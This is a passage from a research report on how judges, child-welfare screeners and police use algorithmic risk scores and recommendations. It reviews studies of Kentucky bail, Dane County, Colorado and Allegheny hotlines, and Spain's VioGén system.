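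Release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%, among low- and moderate-risk defendants. It did not rise similarly among high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation. This comparison assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the law. Albright found no sign that they were diverging beforehand, but Kentucky had changed its scoring method that March, so she had less than three months of earlier data to check.

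Even after a rise of 15 points from 31%, judges still overrode the recommendation in about half of the cases, which may explain why accounts of the reform differ so much in tone. The Intercept (2020) reported that release without bail rose 13 points in the months after Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory, but also complained that judges in places with such tools appear to ignore the recommendations.

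Albright's second comparison is between defendants just below and just above the cut-off, who have nearly the same predicted risk. After the law, judges granted release without money bail 12.7 percentage points more often to those just below it. Some of this gap has other causes, because a score of 14 also changes the label from "moderate" to "high", and defendants who score 14 are more likely to have a felony record. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points, so subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation. Judges granted release without money bail to only 16% of defendants who scored 14, so 6.2 points is an increase of about 40% over that rate.

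However, the law was about 150 pages long and made other changes too. It required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours, so Albright excluded those offences. A harder problem is that it also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Some of the apparent effect could come from judges who were hearing the levels for the first time.

To estimate how many, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap in lenient decisions at this boundary was 9.9 percentage points after the law and 7.9 before it. If the label matters only when a judge hears it, judges were using the levels in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9 divided by 9.9). After allowing for the other 20%, she estimated that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage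 points, or 30% to 40%, for defendants near the cut-off.

That range is narrower than the real uncertainty. It depends on the assumptions that judges used the labels equally often at both boundaries and that those who had not used them before reacted to them like everyone else. It also leaves out the uncertainty in the estimates from before the law, which rest on very few months. The figure has also changed between versions of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. Albright's March 2024 draft gave 50% for marginal cases, and the abstract of another version gave 40%. In December 2025, Albright's CV still listed the paper as under revision for a journal.

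The evidence that the recommendation had some effect is stronger than the evidence for the exact size of that effect. Albright looked separately at people arrested for misdemeanours who had a score of zero, meaning no earlier convictions, missed court dates or pending cases. In this group, release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. New information about risk is unlikely to explain the rise, because a judge can see without a checklist that such people are low-risk.

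These averages do not show which defendants benefited. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Kentucky's tool increased racial disparities in pretrial release. One possible reason is that judges accepted lenient recommendations more readily for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same score, a pattern called selective adherence.

### The cost of a visible mistake

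Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame a judge could expect for a bad release. In a simplified version of her model, a judge releases a defendant if

p × L < D

where p is the chance of misconduct, L is the cost to the judge if a released defendant commits misconduct, and D is the cost to the judge of detaining someone. L includes angry headlines and a lost election. It does not measure the harm to a victim, which is the same whoever takes the blame.

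Suppose that p is 0.25, L is 100 and D is 20. The expected loss from release is 25, which is more than 20, so the judge detains the defendant. Now suppose the legislature recommends release. If the defendant commits a crime, the judge can say that she followed the recommendation, so L falls to 70. The expected loss from release is now 17.5, so she releases him, even though her forecast is still 25%.

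The judge releases anyone whose risk is below D divided by L. The recommendation raises this limit from 20% to about 29%, so the cover it gives her changes her decision only for defendants whose risk is between those two figures. She would have released a defendant with a 10% risk anyway, and she still detains one with a 40% risk. This helps to explain how a recommendation can have a large effect even though judges override it in half of cases.

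A recommendation to detain should have the opposite effect, because it makes a lenient judge look reckless. Suppose the defendant's risk is 18%. With L at 100, the expected loss from release is 18 and the judge releases him. If ignoring a warning raises L to 130, the expected loss rises to 23.4 and she detains him. Albright mentions a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a man given low bail committed a lethal crime. The calls came partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. She also cites a study of US immigration detention, in which release rates fell by 50% after the agency's tool stopped recommending release. But the tool's predictions changed at the same time, so the change in recommendations may not have caused the whole fall.

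Other explanations also fit the Kentucky results. Some judges may have thought the legislature was entitled to decide how often courts use money bail, and obeyed it without thinking about blame. Others may have found it easier to follow the recommendation than to give even a two-word reason for departing from it. Albright is right to claim only that her results are consistent with reduced liability, because court records don't show judges' motives.

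### Automation bias or a response to blame?

The judge in the numerical example does not show automation bias, because she has considered the evidence and formed an estimate. A judge with automation bias might hear that the law recommends release, assume that the case is safe, and never ask about the threatening messages the defendant sent to a witness. But in both cases, the court's records would show a defendant released in line with the recommendation.

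The Kentucky effect is also an awkward example of predictive use, in which decisions change with the score, because the decisions changed while the scores stayed the same.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking judges to estimate a defendant's risk before and after they hear the recommendation. If judges follow the recommendation to avoid blame, their decisions should change but their estimates should not. If they trust it too much, their estimates should change as well. Another test would vary how exposed judges are to blame. A recommendation offers little protection when nobody will learn who made the decision, so if judges are avoiding blame, its effect should shrink in an anonymous exercise with the same files. The effect should also shrink if the recommendation comes from a software company with no public authority. A third test would add to the file a serious warning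 sign that the checklist omits, and record whether judges who receive a recommendation are less likely to find it.

Researchers cannot run any of these tests on Kentucky's data, which do not even record what judges and officers discussed on the telephone. The recommendation had a large effect even for misdemeanour defendants with a score of zero, whose files contained little that a judge could have overlooked. This is a small piece of evidence against automation bias. Albright's explanation also fits the survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers valued risk tools as personal protection.

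The answer matters because making contrary evidence easier to see will not change the decisions of a judge who has already seen it and is worried about the next election. To change her decisions, a court would have to change who is held responsible for a bad outcome.

### One judge with and without the tool

Albright's study does not measure whether Kentucky's judges became better at choosing whom to release. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) used a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, to test whether the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that many American counties use, improves judges' decisions. The tool considers a defendant's age and criminal history, but not race or gender. It gives a score from 1 to 6 for missing court, another from 1 to 6 for new criminal activity, and a yes-or-no flag for new violent crime. A fixed formula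 combines these with other information, such as the county's resources, and recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which is release without a deposit.

The same judge received the assessment and the recommendation in a random half of cases and decided without them in the other half. The published analysis covers 1,891 first-arrest cases and focuses on arrests for new crimes, which occurred in 25% of those cases.

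When a judge imposes cash bail, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done on a signature bond, so the researchers could not count every mistake directly. Randomisation solves part of this problem because both groups should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Suppose each group has 1,000 cases, and 500 people receive signature bonds and stay out of trouble when the judge decides alone, compared with 520 when the judge has the tool. The tool must then have prevented about 20 unnecessary cash bail decisions, although nobody can identify which ones or count those that remain.

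In the real trial, the judge disagreed with the tool in roughly 30% of cases, and the tool was usually harsher. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points, but did not significantly change the overall rate of mistakes, the share of people released and then rearrested, or the share who received cash bail unnecessarily.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked what would have happened if the court had followed the tool every time. No group in the trial was handled this way, so they could only calculate a range for each error rate. Even so, the tool alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail on substantially more people than the judge did. The number of people released and then rearrested would generally not have differed significantly. The evidence clearly favoured the judge if an unnecessary cash bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as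 a release followed by a rearrest. Below that ratio, the comparison was inconclusive, and the evidence did not favour the tool at any weighting. Llama3, an open-source language model that the researchers gave the same facts about each defendant, was also harsher than the judge.

The researchers describe these as interim results that illustrate their method, based on about 40% of the cases enrolled in the trial. The comparison also assumes that the judge treats each case separately. A judge who sees the tool's recommendation in half of all cases may learn how it works and start applying its logic to the other half, which would make the tool look less influential than it is. The researchers limited the analysis to first arrests partly to reduce this risk. Unlike the Kentucky study, the trial cannot separate the effect of the scores from that of the recommendation, because the judge received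 both together.

### What happens when judges override

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) gives a much less flattering picture of judges. It covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm scored defendants on their risk of missing court and of being arrested again, and recommended detention for the 16% of cases with the highest score for new arrests. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

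An override can reflect a disagreement about policy. A judge who thinks the city jails too many people will release some high-scoring defendants even if she accepts their scores. To separate such disagreements from poor prediction, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores. A judge who differed from the algorithm only in leniency would match its performance in this comparison.

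The researchers also had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. They used the city's rota, which in effect assigned cases to judges at random within a shift. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so their cases approximate what would happen if the court released all such defendants. The researchers plotted misconduct against release rates for all 62 judges and extended the line to a release rate of 100%.

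Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and that nearly 70% did worse than they would have done by choosing at random whom to release. On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The *Review of Economic Studies* published the study in 2025, with the 90% figure repeated in the abstract.

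The comparison with random choice is the less certain of the two. It relies on an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have committed misconduct if the court had released everyone. Among the defendants whom judges released, the rate was 15.9%, so the judges seem to have done worse than random choice. But the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, and the share of judges who did worse than chance has a standard error of 14 points. The 90% figure is more certain, with a standard error of about six points, and it held up when the researchers tried other ways of extending the line.

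Another objection is that the judges may have had aims the algorithm ignored. For example, they might have tolerated missed court dates to prevent violence. The researchers found similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only new violent crime, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. The law in this city also allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so it is easier to call their choices mistakes than it is with sentencing decisions, where judges can pursue several aims.

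Some of the mistakes probably came from money bail. When a judge sets bail at a few thousand dollars, release depends on whether the defendant can pay, so a dangerous defendant may go home while a harmless one stays in jail. The less accurate judges used money bail more often and did worse among the defendants who paid it.

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on the factors it used, but they seem to have made better use of facts outside the score. In a survey, they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug problems and finances, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The more accurate judges were also more likely to order treatment or counselling, and they tended to produce smaller racial disparities among defendants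 with the same misconduct risk.

This is closer to orienting use, since a judge who knows that the score already covers a defendant's record can spend her few minutes on what it leaves out. However, the study did not observe what judges read or in what order, so it cannot show that the score directed their attention. A court also could not easily identify the best judges. Gender, race, politics and years of experience did not predict which judges did best, although former police officers were less likely to be among them. The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to rank them, but judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second.

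The less accurate judges also reacted more strongly to violent crimes by released defendants. After hearing a case in which a defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants in other cases, with no detectable improvement in misconduct rates. Angelova and colleagues interpret this as a failure to filter out noise. Albright notes that the judges could equally be responding to blame. A violent crime by someone on release draws attention to lenient judges, so they would be blamed more for the next mistake even if the next defendant is no more dangerous.

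Elections help to separate these explanations because a judge's exposure to criticism rises on a known date. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) examines bail judges running in competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, these judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and shortly afterwards their decisions returned to normal. Judges have no obvious reason to trust an algorithm more just before an election than just after it, so the pattern suggests that fear of blame affects whether they comply. However, a judge who wants to look tough might detain more high-risk defendants even without an algorithm. Misconduct rates changed little, so the increased compliance did not make the decisions noticeably better.

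### Why the studies disagree about human judgement

In Dane County, the judge was better than the tool at avoiding unnecessary bail, while in the mid-Atlantic city, most judges did worse than the algorithm. Much of this difference may come from how the researchers treated the cut-off. Ben-Michael and colleagues judged the tool by its actual recommendations, so a harsh cut-off counted against it. Angelova and colleagues moved the algorithm's cut-off until it released as many people as the judge did, so their comparison depended only on how well it ranked defendants.

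The same tool can do worse in the first comparison and better in the second. Suppose a court has 100 defendants, 25 of whom would be rearrested if released on a signature bond.

| Who decides | People given cash bail | Unnecessary cash bail | Released and rearrested | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 20 | 12 | 17 | 29 |
| Tool with its own cut-off | 40 | 26 | 11 | 37 |
| Tool with the judge's bail rate | 20 | 10 | 15 | 25 |

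With its own cut-off, this hypothetical tool makes eight more mistakes than the judge, because it recommends cash bail for twice as many people. If the court raises the cut-off so that only the 20 highest-scoring defendants receive cash bail, the tool makes four fewer mistakes than the judge. The tool's ranking of defendants is the same under both cut-offs, and it is better than the judge's. Nobody has shown that the Public Safety Assessment ranks defendants better than judges do in Dane County, but the trial's results do not rule it out.

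The studies also differ in how many judges they cover. The Wisconsin trial had only one, who might have been among the best 10% in the mid-Atlantic city, so even with randomised cases it can't show how a typical judge would perform. The mid-Atlantic study covers 62 judges, but it relies on extrapolation where the trial could rely on random assignment.

The judges may also have had different information. In the mid-Atlantic city, they generally chose bail conditions before the hearing, based on a written report. The hearing usually lasted less than five minutes, the prosecutor was almost never there, and judges typically asked the defendant no questions. They therefore had few opportunities to learn anything that was not already on paper. Judges elsewhere, with more time and arguments from both sides, might not do as badly.

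A rule that made judges follow the tool would therefore have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it in Dane County. In the mid-Atlantic city, it would probably have reduced misconduct at the same release rate, but only if the court had first decided how many people to release and set the cut-off to match. It would also have stopped the best judges from acting on the facts that made them better than the algorithm.

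## Child-abuse hotlines: risk scores in the hands of caseworkers

Child-protection agencies in the United States receive about four million reports of suspected abuse or neglect a year, involving about a tenth of the country's children. For each report, staff must decide, often within minutes, whether to send an investigator to the family's home. As with bail, only one kind of mistake is easy to find, because a child whom nobody visited may turn up in hospital, but after a visit nobody can tell whether the child would have been safe without it.

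Several counties now show staff a risk score when they make this decision. The bail studies measured a tool's influence mainly by how far decisions moved towards it. In a Colorado trial, decisions hardly moved towards the score, yet children seem to have suffered fewer injuries. This is the best field evidence for orienting use, where a forecast guides attention, but several of the trial's main estimates are hard to distinguish from chance.

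### A score that leaves out the allegation

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes how the Colorado county handled reports. Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about five social workers each went through the reports that had come in since the last meeting. A team read the allegation aloud, looked up the family's history with the agency and the courts, and took notes in a shared document. All its members then had to agree on whether to investigate. The teams investigated about 30% of reports. Some of the other families received voluntary services or a visit from the police, and the rest often never learned that anyone had reported them.

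The tool scored each child from 1 to 20 for the chance that the agency would remove the child from home within two years. That chance was under 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics, a research group in New Zealand, built the model from about 500,000 records of earlier reports. In a random pair of children, one whom the agency later removed and one whom it did not, the model would give the removed child the higher risk 76% of the time.

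The model did not use the new allegation. Most of its predictive power came from the household's past contact with the agency, which the workers could also look up. A child with no history would therefore get a low score even if the caller clearly described sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate. A child with a long history would get a high score even if the caller described nothing that the law counts as abuse or neglect. The workers' training included examples like these, so they knew that the score did not measure whether the current call warranted an investigation.

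This makes simple deference harder than it was for Kentucky's judges, who received recommendations. A hotline team that saw a score of 17 still had to work out what it implied about the allegation, such as a teacher's report of a bruise.

### Fewer injuries without more investigations

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. Teams could see the scores for a randomly chosen half or so of households and saw none for the rest. A household stayed in its group if someone reported it again, so the researchers could compare families whose teams always had the tool with families whose teams never did. Using the tool was voluntary, but teams wrote the score in their notes in 73% of cases where one was available.

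Grimon and Mills measured the results with statewide hospital records. Doctors seldom record maltreatment as a diagnosis, so the researchers combined six signs of possible maltreatment into a harm index: urgent admissions, injuries, avoidable emergency visits, exposure to drugs or alcohol, deliberate injuries and diagnosed maltreatment. They counted only events at least 30 days after the report, because an investigation can itself lead to a doctor's visit.

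Children whose teams could see the score had about 13 injury admissions per 100 children, compared with 17 per 100 for the others. This is a 21% reduction, whereas earlier versions of the study gave 29%. The harm index fell by 0.05 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely values are spread). Children the agency placed in foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than other children, so the improvement was about a ninth of that gap.

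The teams achieved this without changing the overall rate of investigation. High-scoring and low-scoring children were about equally likely to receive a visit, whether or not the team could see the score. A manager who judged use of the tool by how often decisions matched its scores would have concluded that the workers were ignoring it.

Grimon and Mills give two reasons why a useful score might have so little connection with the decision. First, the model did not include the current allegation, which often determines whether the law requires or permits an investigation. Second, many high-scoring families were already well known to the agency. Thirty percent of children with a score of 20 had been through an investigation in the previous year, so even though their predicted risk was high, another investigation might have done little to reduce it.

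### Judging the choices by the children nobody visited

If the number of investigations stayed the same and the teams did not investigate more high-scoring children, they must have chosen differently among children with similar scores. The researchers looked for evidence of this among the children the teams decided not to investigate.

Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 children, and in each group, 100 would be seriously hurt if nobody visited them. Random assignment makes the groups alike in this respect. The teams investigate 300 children in each group.

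| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Children investigated | 300 | 300 |
| Endangered children among them | 30 | 44 |
| Children not investigated | 700 | 700 |
| Endangered children among them, who are later hurt | 70 (10%) | 56 (8%) |

A visit may prevent harm, so researchers cannot count the endangered children among those investigated. They can instead count how many of the other 700 children were later hurt. If fewer were hurt when teams had the score, and the groups were alike at the start, the teams with the score must have sent investigators to more of the endangered children.

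In the trial, the harm index among children whom the teams did not investigate, about 70% of the total, was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the teams had the score. If investigations had no effect on harm, better choices would only have moved endangered children into the investigated group, and the harm index in that group would have risen by about 0.14. But the overall fall in harm implies that the index also fell by about 0.03 among investigated children. This rough calculation suggests that the visits helped the additional endangered children who received them, though it is subject to the uncertainty in both estimates.

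Another possible explanation is that teams with the score gave more help to the families they did not investigate. Grimon and Mills found no overall increase in the services they could measure, but they could not measure them all. The teams also had the score when someone reported the same child again, so better later decisions could also have contributed. Among children whom the agency never investigated during the trial, the estimate was similar but less precise.

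Investigators' findings in the homes are a useful check because they do not depend on hospital records. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the investigated children when the team had the score, compared with 6% when it did not. They did not normally see the score themselves, so a high score is unlikely to have made them search harder.

### Did the score change what teams discussed?

Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams some of the work of piecing together a family's history and drew their attention to how the new report fitted into it. A team that sees a score of 17 might ask about things the score doesn't show, such as what has changed since the last investigation or which parent the child now lives with.

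Their evidence comes from the teams' notes, which they sorted into 131 topics with a language-processing model. They then tried to predict from the topics whether a team had been able to see the score. The predictions were only slightly better than chance. Given a random pair of reports, one with a score available and one without, the method identified the one with the score about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

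The researchers then counted words that they expected to become more common when the team could see the score. Mentions of siblings or custody rose by 4.1 percentage points, and words about time or urgency, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", rose by 4.3 points. The second result is less informative because the list also includes "history", "past" and the name of the state's record system. A team that wrote "long history" after seeing a high score would add to the count, although the score already summarises that history. The rise in words about siblings and custody fits the explanation better, but the statistical evidence for it is weaker.

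Better evidence is that nearly all of the reduction in harm was among children with complicated cases. The researchers measured complexity in three ways, one of which was whether the notes contained a question mark or a word such as "unclear". About half of cases had such notes, and in these the harm index fell by about 0.1 standard deviations, but it did not change in the rest. This pattern alone would also fit predictive use, because people defer most readily when they are unsure. But if uncertain teams had simply deferred, investigations should have shifted towards high scores, and they did not.

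The researchers could not tell whether the score itself mattered or only reminded teams to consider the family's history. For 11% of the children whose teams were supposed to see a score, the team checked but the system did not show one. These children did no better than those in the comparison group, so checking for a score does not seem to be enough to improve outcomes, though this group was small. A clearer test would be to give some teams only a written reminder to consider the family's history, much as experimenters have compared flags with recommended moves in chess.

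### How certain the trial's results are

If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference in injuries at least as large as the one observed about 7% of the time (p = 0.068). A 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. The evidence for a reduction in the harm index is slightly stronger (p = 0.046). The result for children the teams did not investigate, the researchers' main evidence of better choices, is significant only at the 10% level.

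The researchers registered the six hospital measures before the trial, but not the method of combining them. They report that several other methods gave similar results, the weakest with a p-value of 0.100. All six measures moved in the right direction, although diagnosed maltreatment, the most direct measure, was too rare for a clear result.

When teams had the score, 60% fewer children fell into the worst 1% of the harm index. But that group included only about 47 children in the trial, and the researchers had not registered the comparison in advance. The trial was also too small to show whether the tool affected how often the agency later removed children from their homes.

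The effects on inequality are even less certain. Without the score, harm was higher among Black children, Hispanic children, low-income children and girls than among other children. With it, these gaps shrank by an estimated 50% to 80%, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result when all four groups were tested together. Grimon and Mills have since found that their statistical software mishandled that test, and they no longer rely on the result. They also removed 544 children whose reports had gone to overflow meetings where nobody consulted the tool. Including these children had weakly and misleadingly suggested that teams with the score were less likely to investigate high-scoring children.

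Decisions about Black children did appear to follow the score. Without the tool, Black children with below-average risk scores were 60 percentage points more likely to face an investigation than other children with similar scores. When teams could see the score, the gap nearly disappeared. This looks more like predictive use than orienting use, since teams seem to have decided against investigating because the score was low. It may also have spared families an unnecessary and distressing visit. But only 170 children in the trial were recorded as Black, and some groups in the comparison had as few as 23 children. The researchers found no increase in harm among the low-scoring Black children, but they could easily have missed one in such a small sample.

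### When services follow the score

A trial in Northampton County produced a different pattern. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, tested a risk score given to the supervisors who decide which child-protection cases need closer scrutiny. Over 14 months, the trial covered 4,752 referrals of children. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for those at lower risk. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

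Decisions varied with the score, which suggests that staff used it as a prediction. But a high score may instead have led a supervisor to order another home visit, which found a danger that justified the placement.

The case files could help to distinguish these explanations, which the increase in placements alone cannot do. Suppose supervisors place 50 high-scoring children in foster care when they cannot see the score and 65 when they can. If the files of the 65 document as much danger, on average, as those of the 50, closer scrutiny probably accounts for the extra placements. If they document less, supervisors probably relied on the score in place of the missing evidence.

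The contrast with Colorado may arise partly because the scores supported different decisions. A hotline team has to apply a legal standard to a new allegation that the score doesn't reflect. A supervisor dividing scrutiny among existing cases needs to know which children are at greatest risk, and a risk score comes much closer to measuring that. A supervisor may therefore have more reason to give weight to the score.

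The fall in later reports is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a fall in injuries. Reports can fall because a child in foster care no longer lives with the family that a neighbour might report. Grimon and Mills also found that reports were an unreliable measure of harm. In Colorado, when teams had the score, reports from the police fell by 12.5% and reports from school staff and other education professionals rose by 7.6%. Neither change was statistically significant.

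If high scores lead to more placements, a county that later retrains a model to predict placement will use data that include children it placed partly because of their scores. The model will then seem more accurate than it is. In this feedback loop, acting on a forecast changes the data later used to judge or retrain the model. Hospital records of injuries are a better check because the agency does not decide which children are injured.

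### What caseworkers said about the scores

Notes include only what someone chose to write down, but in Douglas County, another Colorado county with a similar tool, researchers recorded the meetings themselves. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 reports. The teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, including about three on the family's history and four and a half on the new allegation.

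When a score matched what a team had already decided, the team welcomed it and moved on. One worker said that a low score "sounds about right". The researchers never heard anyone question such a score. Workers sometimes made a game of guessing the score before looking at the screen.

Teams paid attention to very high and very low scores but made little use of those in between. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me", and another team gave little weight to an 8. The same screen showed the chance of removal at each score, which was less than 5% for scores below 9, but the workers discussed only the score, as did teams in the larger Colorado trial. The workers seem to have treated the middle of the scale as a 50% chance of removal, or at least as no information, when it meant that removal was unlikely.

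Teams discussed the score most when they disagreed with it, usually to explain why they thought it was wrong. They said that it gave too much weight to the past and to factors such as parents' drinking, or that it missed the context. Some of these objections were sound. In one case, workers thought that the score reflected allegations against a biological parent with whom the child did not stay overnight, while the new report concerned a step-parent. But workers also misunderstood the model. They often assumed that a parent's criminal record had raised the score, although the model did not use criminal records, and some admitted that they had not read the training materials.

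The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In the first, a team had decided not to investigate a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, one worker brought up the child's cuts again. They might have come from scratching, but nobody could rule out abuse. In the second, the team had set aside an allegation of sexual abuse because another report about the child was already open. A score of 20 made one worker uncomfortable, and the team contacted the colleagues handling the other report to combine the two.

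In both cases, the workers moved their decision toward the score, but they also went back to something specific in the file. This is closer to using the score to direct their attention than to deferring to it.

The county randomly withheld the score from some teams, so only some of the 207 decisions could have changed in response to it, and the two changes should be counted against those alone. Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant association between scores and decisions (p = 0.72), but their sample was too small to exclude a substantial one. From the figures they report, the odds of an investigation at a score of 20 could plausibly be anywhere from about a sixth to three times the odds at a score of 1.

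Timing may explain why the score seemed to matter so little in these meetings. In Douglas County, teams had instructions to open the score after discussing the case and reaching an initial view. In the larger Colorado trial, a worker read out the score after the team had heard the allegation but before it deliberated. A score that the team hears early can affect which questions it asks, but by the end of the discussion the score can only confirm or challenge a decision the team already has arguments to defend. However, the studies took place in different counties and at different stages of adoption, so other differences could also be responsible.

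The workers also knew that researchers were recording them, and may have wanted to appear independent of the software. As with the bail judges, a score can put pressure on people who do not believe it. One team worried that a supervisor might overturn its decision not to investigate "because of the score".

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

In these trials, researchers varied whether staff could see a score, but they did not deliberately make the scores wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault produced wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, examines how hotline workers handled them. It extends a paper the same researchers presented in 2020.

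The county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. One model estimated the chance that the agency would place a child outside the home, and another the chance that someone would report the child again. The worker saw a single number from 1 to 20, which was the highest score from either model for any child in the report. The county later discovered that the system had miscalculated some inputs, mainly because database searches wrongly returned zeros. For example, a family with six earlier reports could appear to have none.

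Workers' decisions matched the scores more closely after the tool was introduced, so the workers were not ignoring them. But they were less likely to follow a score that the fault had distorted. They also avoided omission errors by investigating families whose risk the tool had underestimated.

This is reassuring, because these were real decisions and nobody had told the workers to expect mistakes, but it does not prove that they could recognise a faulty score. Suppose a fault lowers the score for the family with six earlier reports from 17 to 9, and a worker sees those reports in the records and decides to investigate. She may have realised that the 9 was wrong, or she may have paid it little attention. Either way, she used information that the model had lost, which a worker who could see only the score could not have done.

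The faults were also often mild, so most of the scores were still reasonably informative about risk. The researchers identified wrong scores partly by recalculating them later, when the county's records might name a different adult as the suspected abuser, so some scores counted as wrong may have been correct given the information available when the call came in.

### Making investigation the default

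Allegheny County also required a supervisor's approval for some decisions about the highest-scoring reports. If any child in a report had a placement score of 18 or more, a worker needed that approval to close the case without an investigation. The rule turns a high risk score into a recommendation to investigate, and makes closing the case without an investigation slower and more exposed to criticism.

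Fogliato and colleagues found a slight tendency towards automation bias under this rule, though workers still overrode the tool appropriately in most cases. The decisions alone do not show why some workers wrongly followed a flag. They may have trusted it too much, or they may have wanted to avoid an argument with a supervisor or later blame, as Albright suggests Kentucky's judges did.

Caseworkers might treat even a coloured label as a recommendation. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States that displayed scores in bands from green to red. They report that investigations increased where the label changed from orange to red, although the predicted risk on either side was nearly the same. But investigations unexpectedly fell at the boundary between very low and low risk, and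 there was no effect at most boundaries, so the increase could be due to chance.

Their main results are too inconsistent to rely on. The paper's summary states that the tool reduced investigations of low-risk children, but one passage in the results attributes the overall effect to an increase in those investigations. Only morning meetings could display the score, so the method depends on comparing morning and afternoon meetings before and after the tool's introduction. The authors acknowledge that unreliable time records made this comparison impossible. After the introduction, morning teams investigated 48% of cases and afternoon teams 37%, but without reliable earlier records, nobody can tell whether morning teams had always investigated more.

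Grimon and Mills used their trial data to estimate whether a default like Allegheny County's would have helped in Colorado. They looked at children with a score of 20 whom the teams had decided not to investigate. When the teams could not see the score, later harm to these children was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so compulsory investigations might have protected some of them. When the teams could see the score, it was only 0.1 above. The difference is significant only at the 10% level, but it suggests that teams free to disagree with the score had already found most of the children a default was meant to catch.

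The researchers also considered a rule that would investigate only the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed, in the rule's favour, that children whom the teams had investigated but the rule would skip would come to no extra harm. Even so, the rule did not clearly outperform teams that could see the score. It would also have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did without the tool, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm for those groups. The rule would have broken state law, because a child with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse could have scored too low to be investigated.

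## Police forecasts: domestic-violence ratings and patrol maps

Allegheny County attached a default action only to its highest scores, whereas Spain's police attach one to every rating in VioGén, a national system for domestic-violence cases. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, VioGén rates the risk that he will attack her again, and the rating sets the minimum protection the police must give her. Other police forces have used maps of where crime is likely to decide where to send patrols.

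These tools go wrong in different ways. If VioGén rates a woman's risk too low, she may get a list of phone numbers when she needs a guard. A patrol map affects which streets officers watch rather than how they treat a particular person, and therefore affects which crimes enter the records that the software uses for its next map.

### From a questionnaire to a police guard

VioGén started in July 2007. By January 2025 it had handled the cases of more than 831,500 women, according to the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the Interior Ministry's current rules for the system.

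The police officer fills in a questionnaire, and the rules forbid the woman to fill it in herself. *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja* (González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, 2018) reproduces a version with 39 risk indicators. Some concern the violence, such as whether the man used a weapon and whether the attacks have worsened in the past six months. Others cover his jealousy, criminal record and addictions. The questionnaire also covers whether the woman is pregnant, depends on him for money or has children to look after, and the last indicator is whether she thinks he could kill her.

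A fixed formula converts the answers into a level of risk. The software does not learn from new cases. Officers must complete the assessment before the woman leaves the police station. They must later repeat it with a second questionnaire that also covers signs that the risk is falling, such as the man keeping away from her.

| Level since 2025 | Examples of required protection | Reassessment |
|---|---|---|
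| Low | Emergency numbers, a 24-hour police contact, calls or visits | Within 60 days, or 90 if no court measures are in force |
| Medium | Occasional checks at her home, workplace and children's school | Within 30 days |
| High | Frequent checks on the man's movements, a request for an electronic tag | Within 7 days |
| Extreme | Permanent protection by officers in person | Within 72 hours |

Officers may raise a rating if they see signs of danger that the questionnaire does not cover, but they may not lower it. In this report's terms, the rating is a recommendation, and the rules make its use predictive. Even an officer who has thought hard about a case must provide at least the protection set for the rating on the screen.

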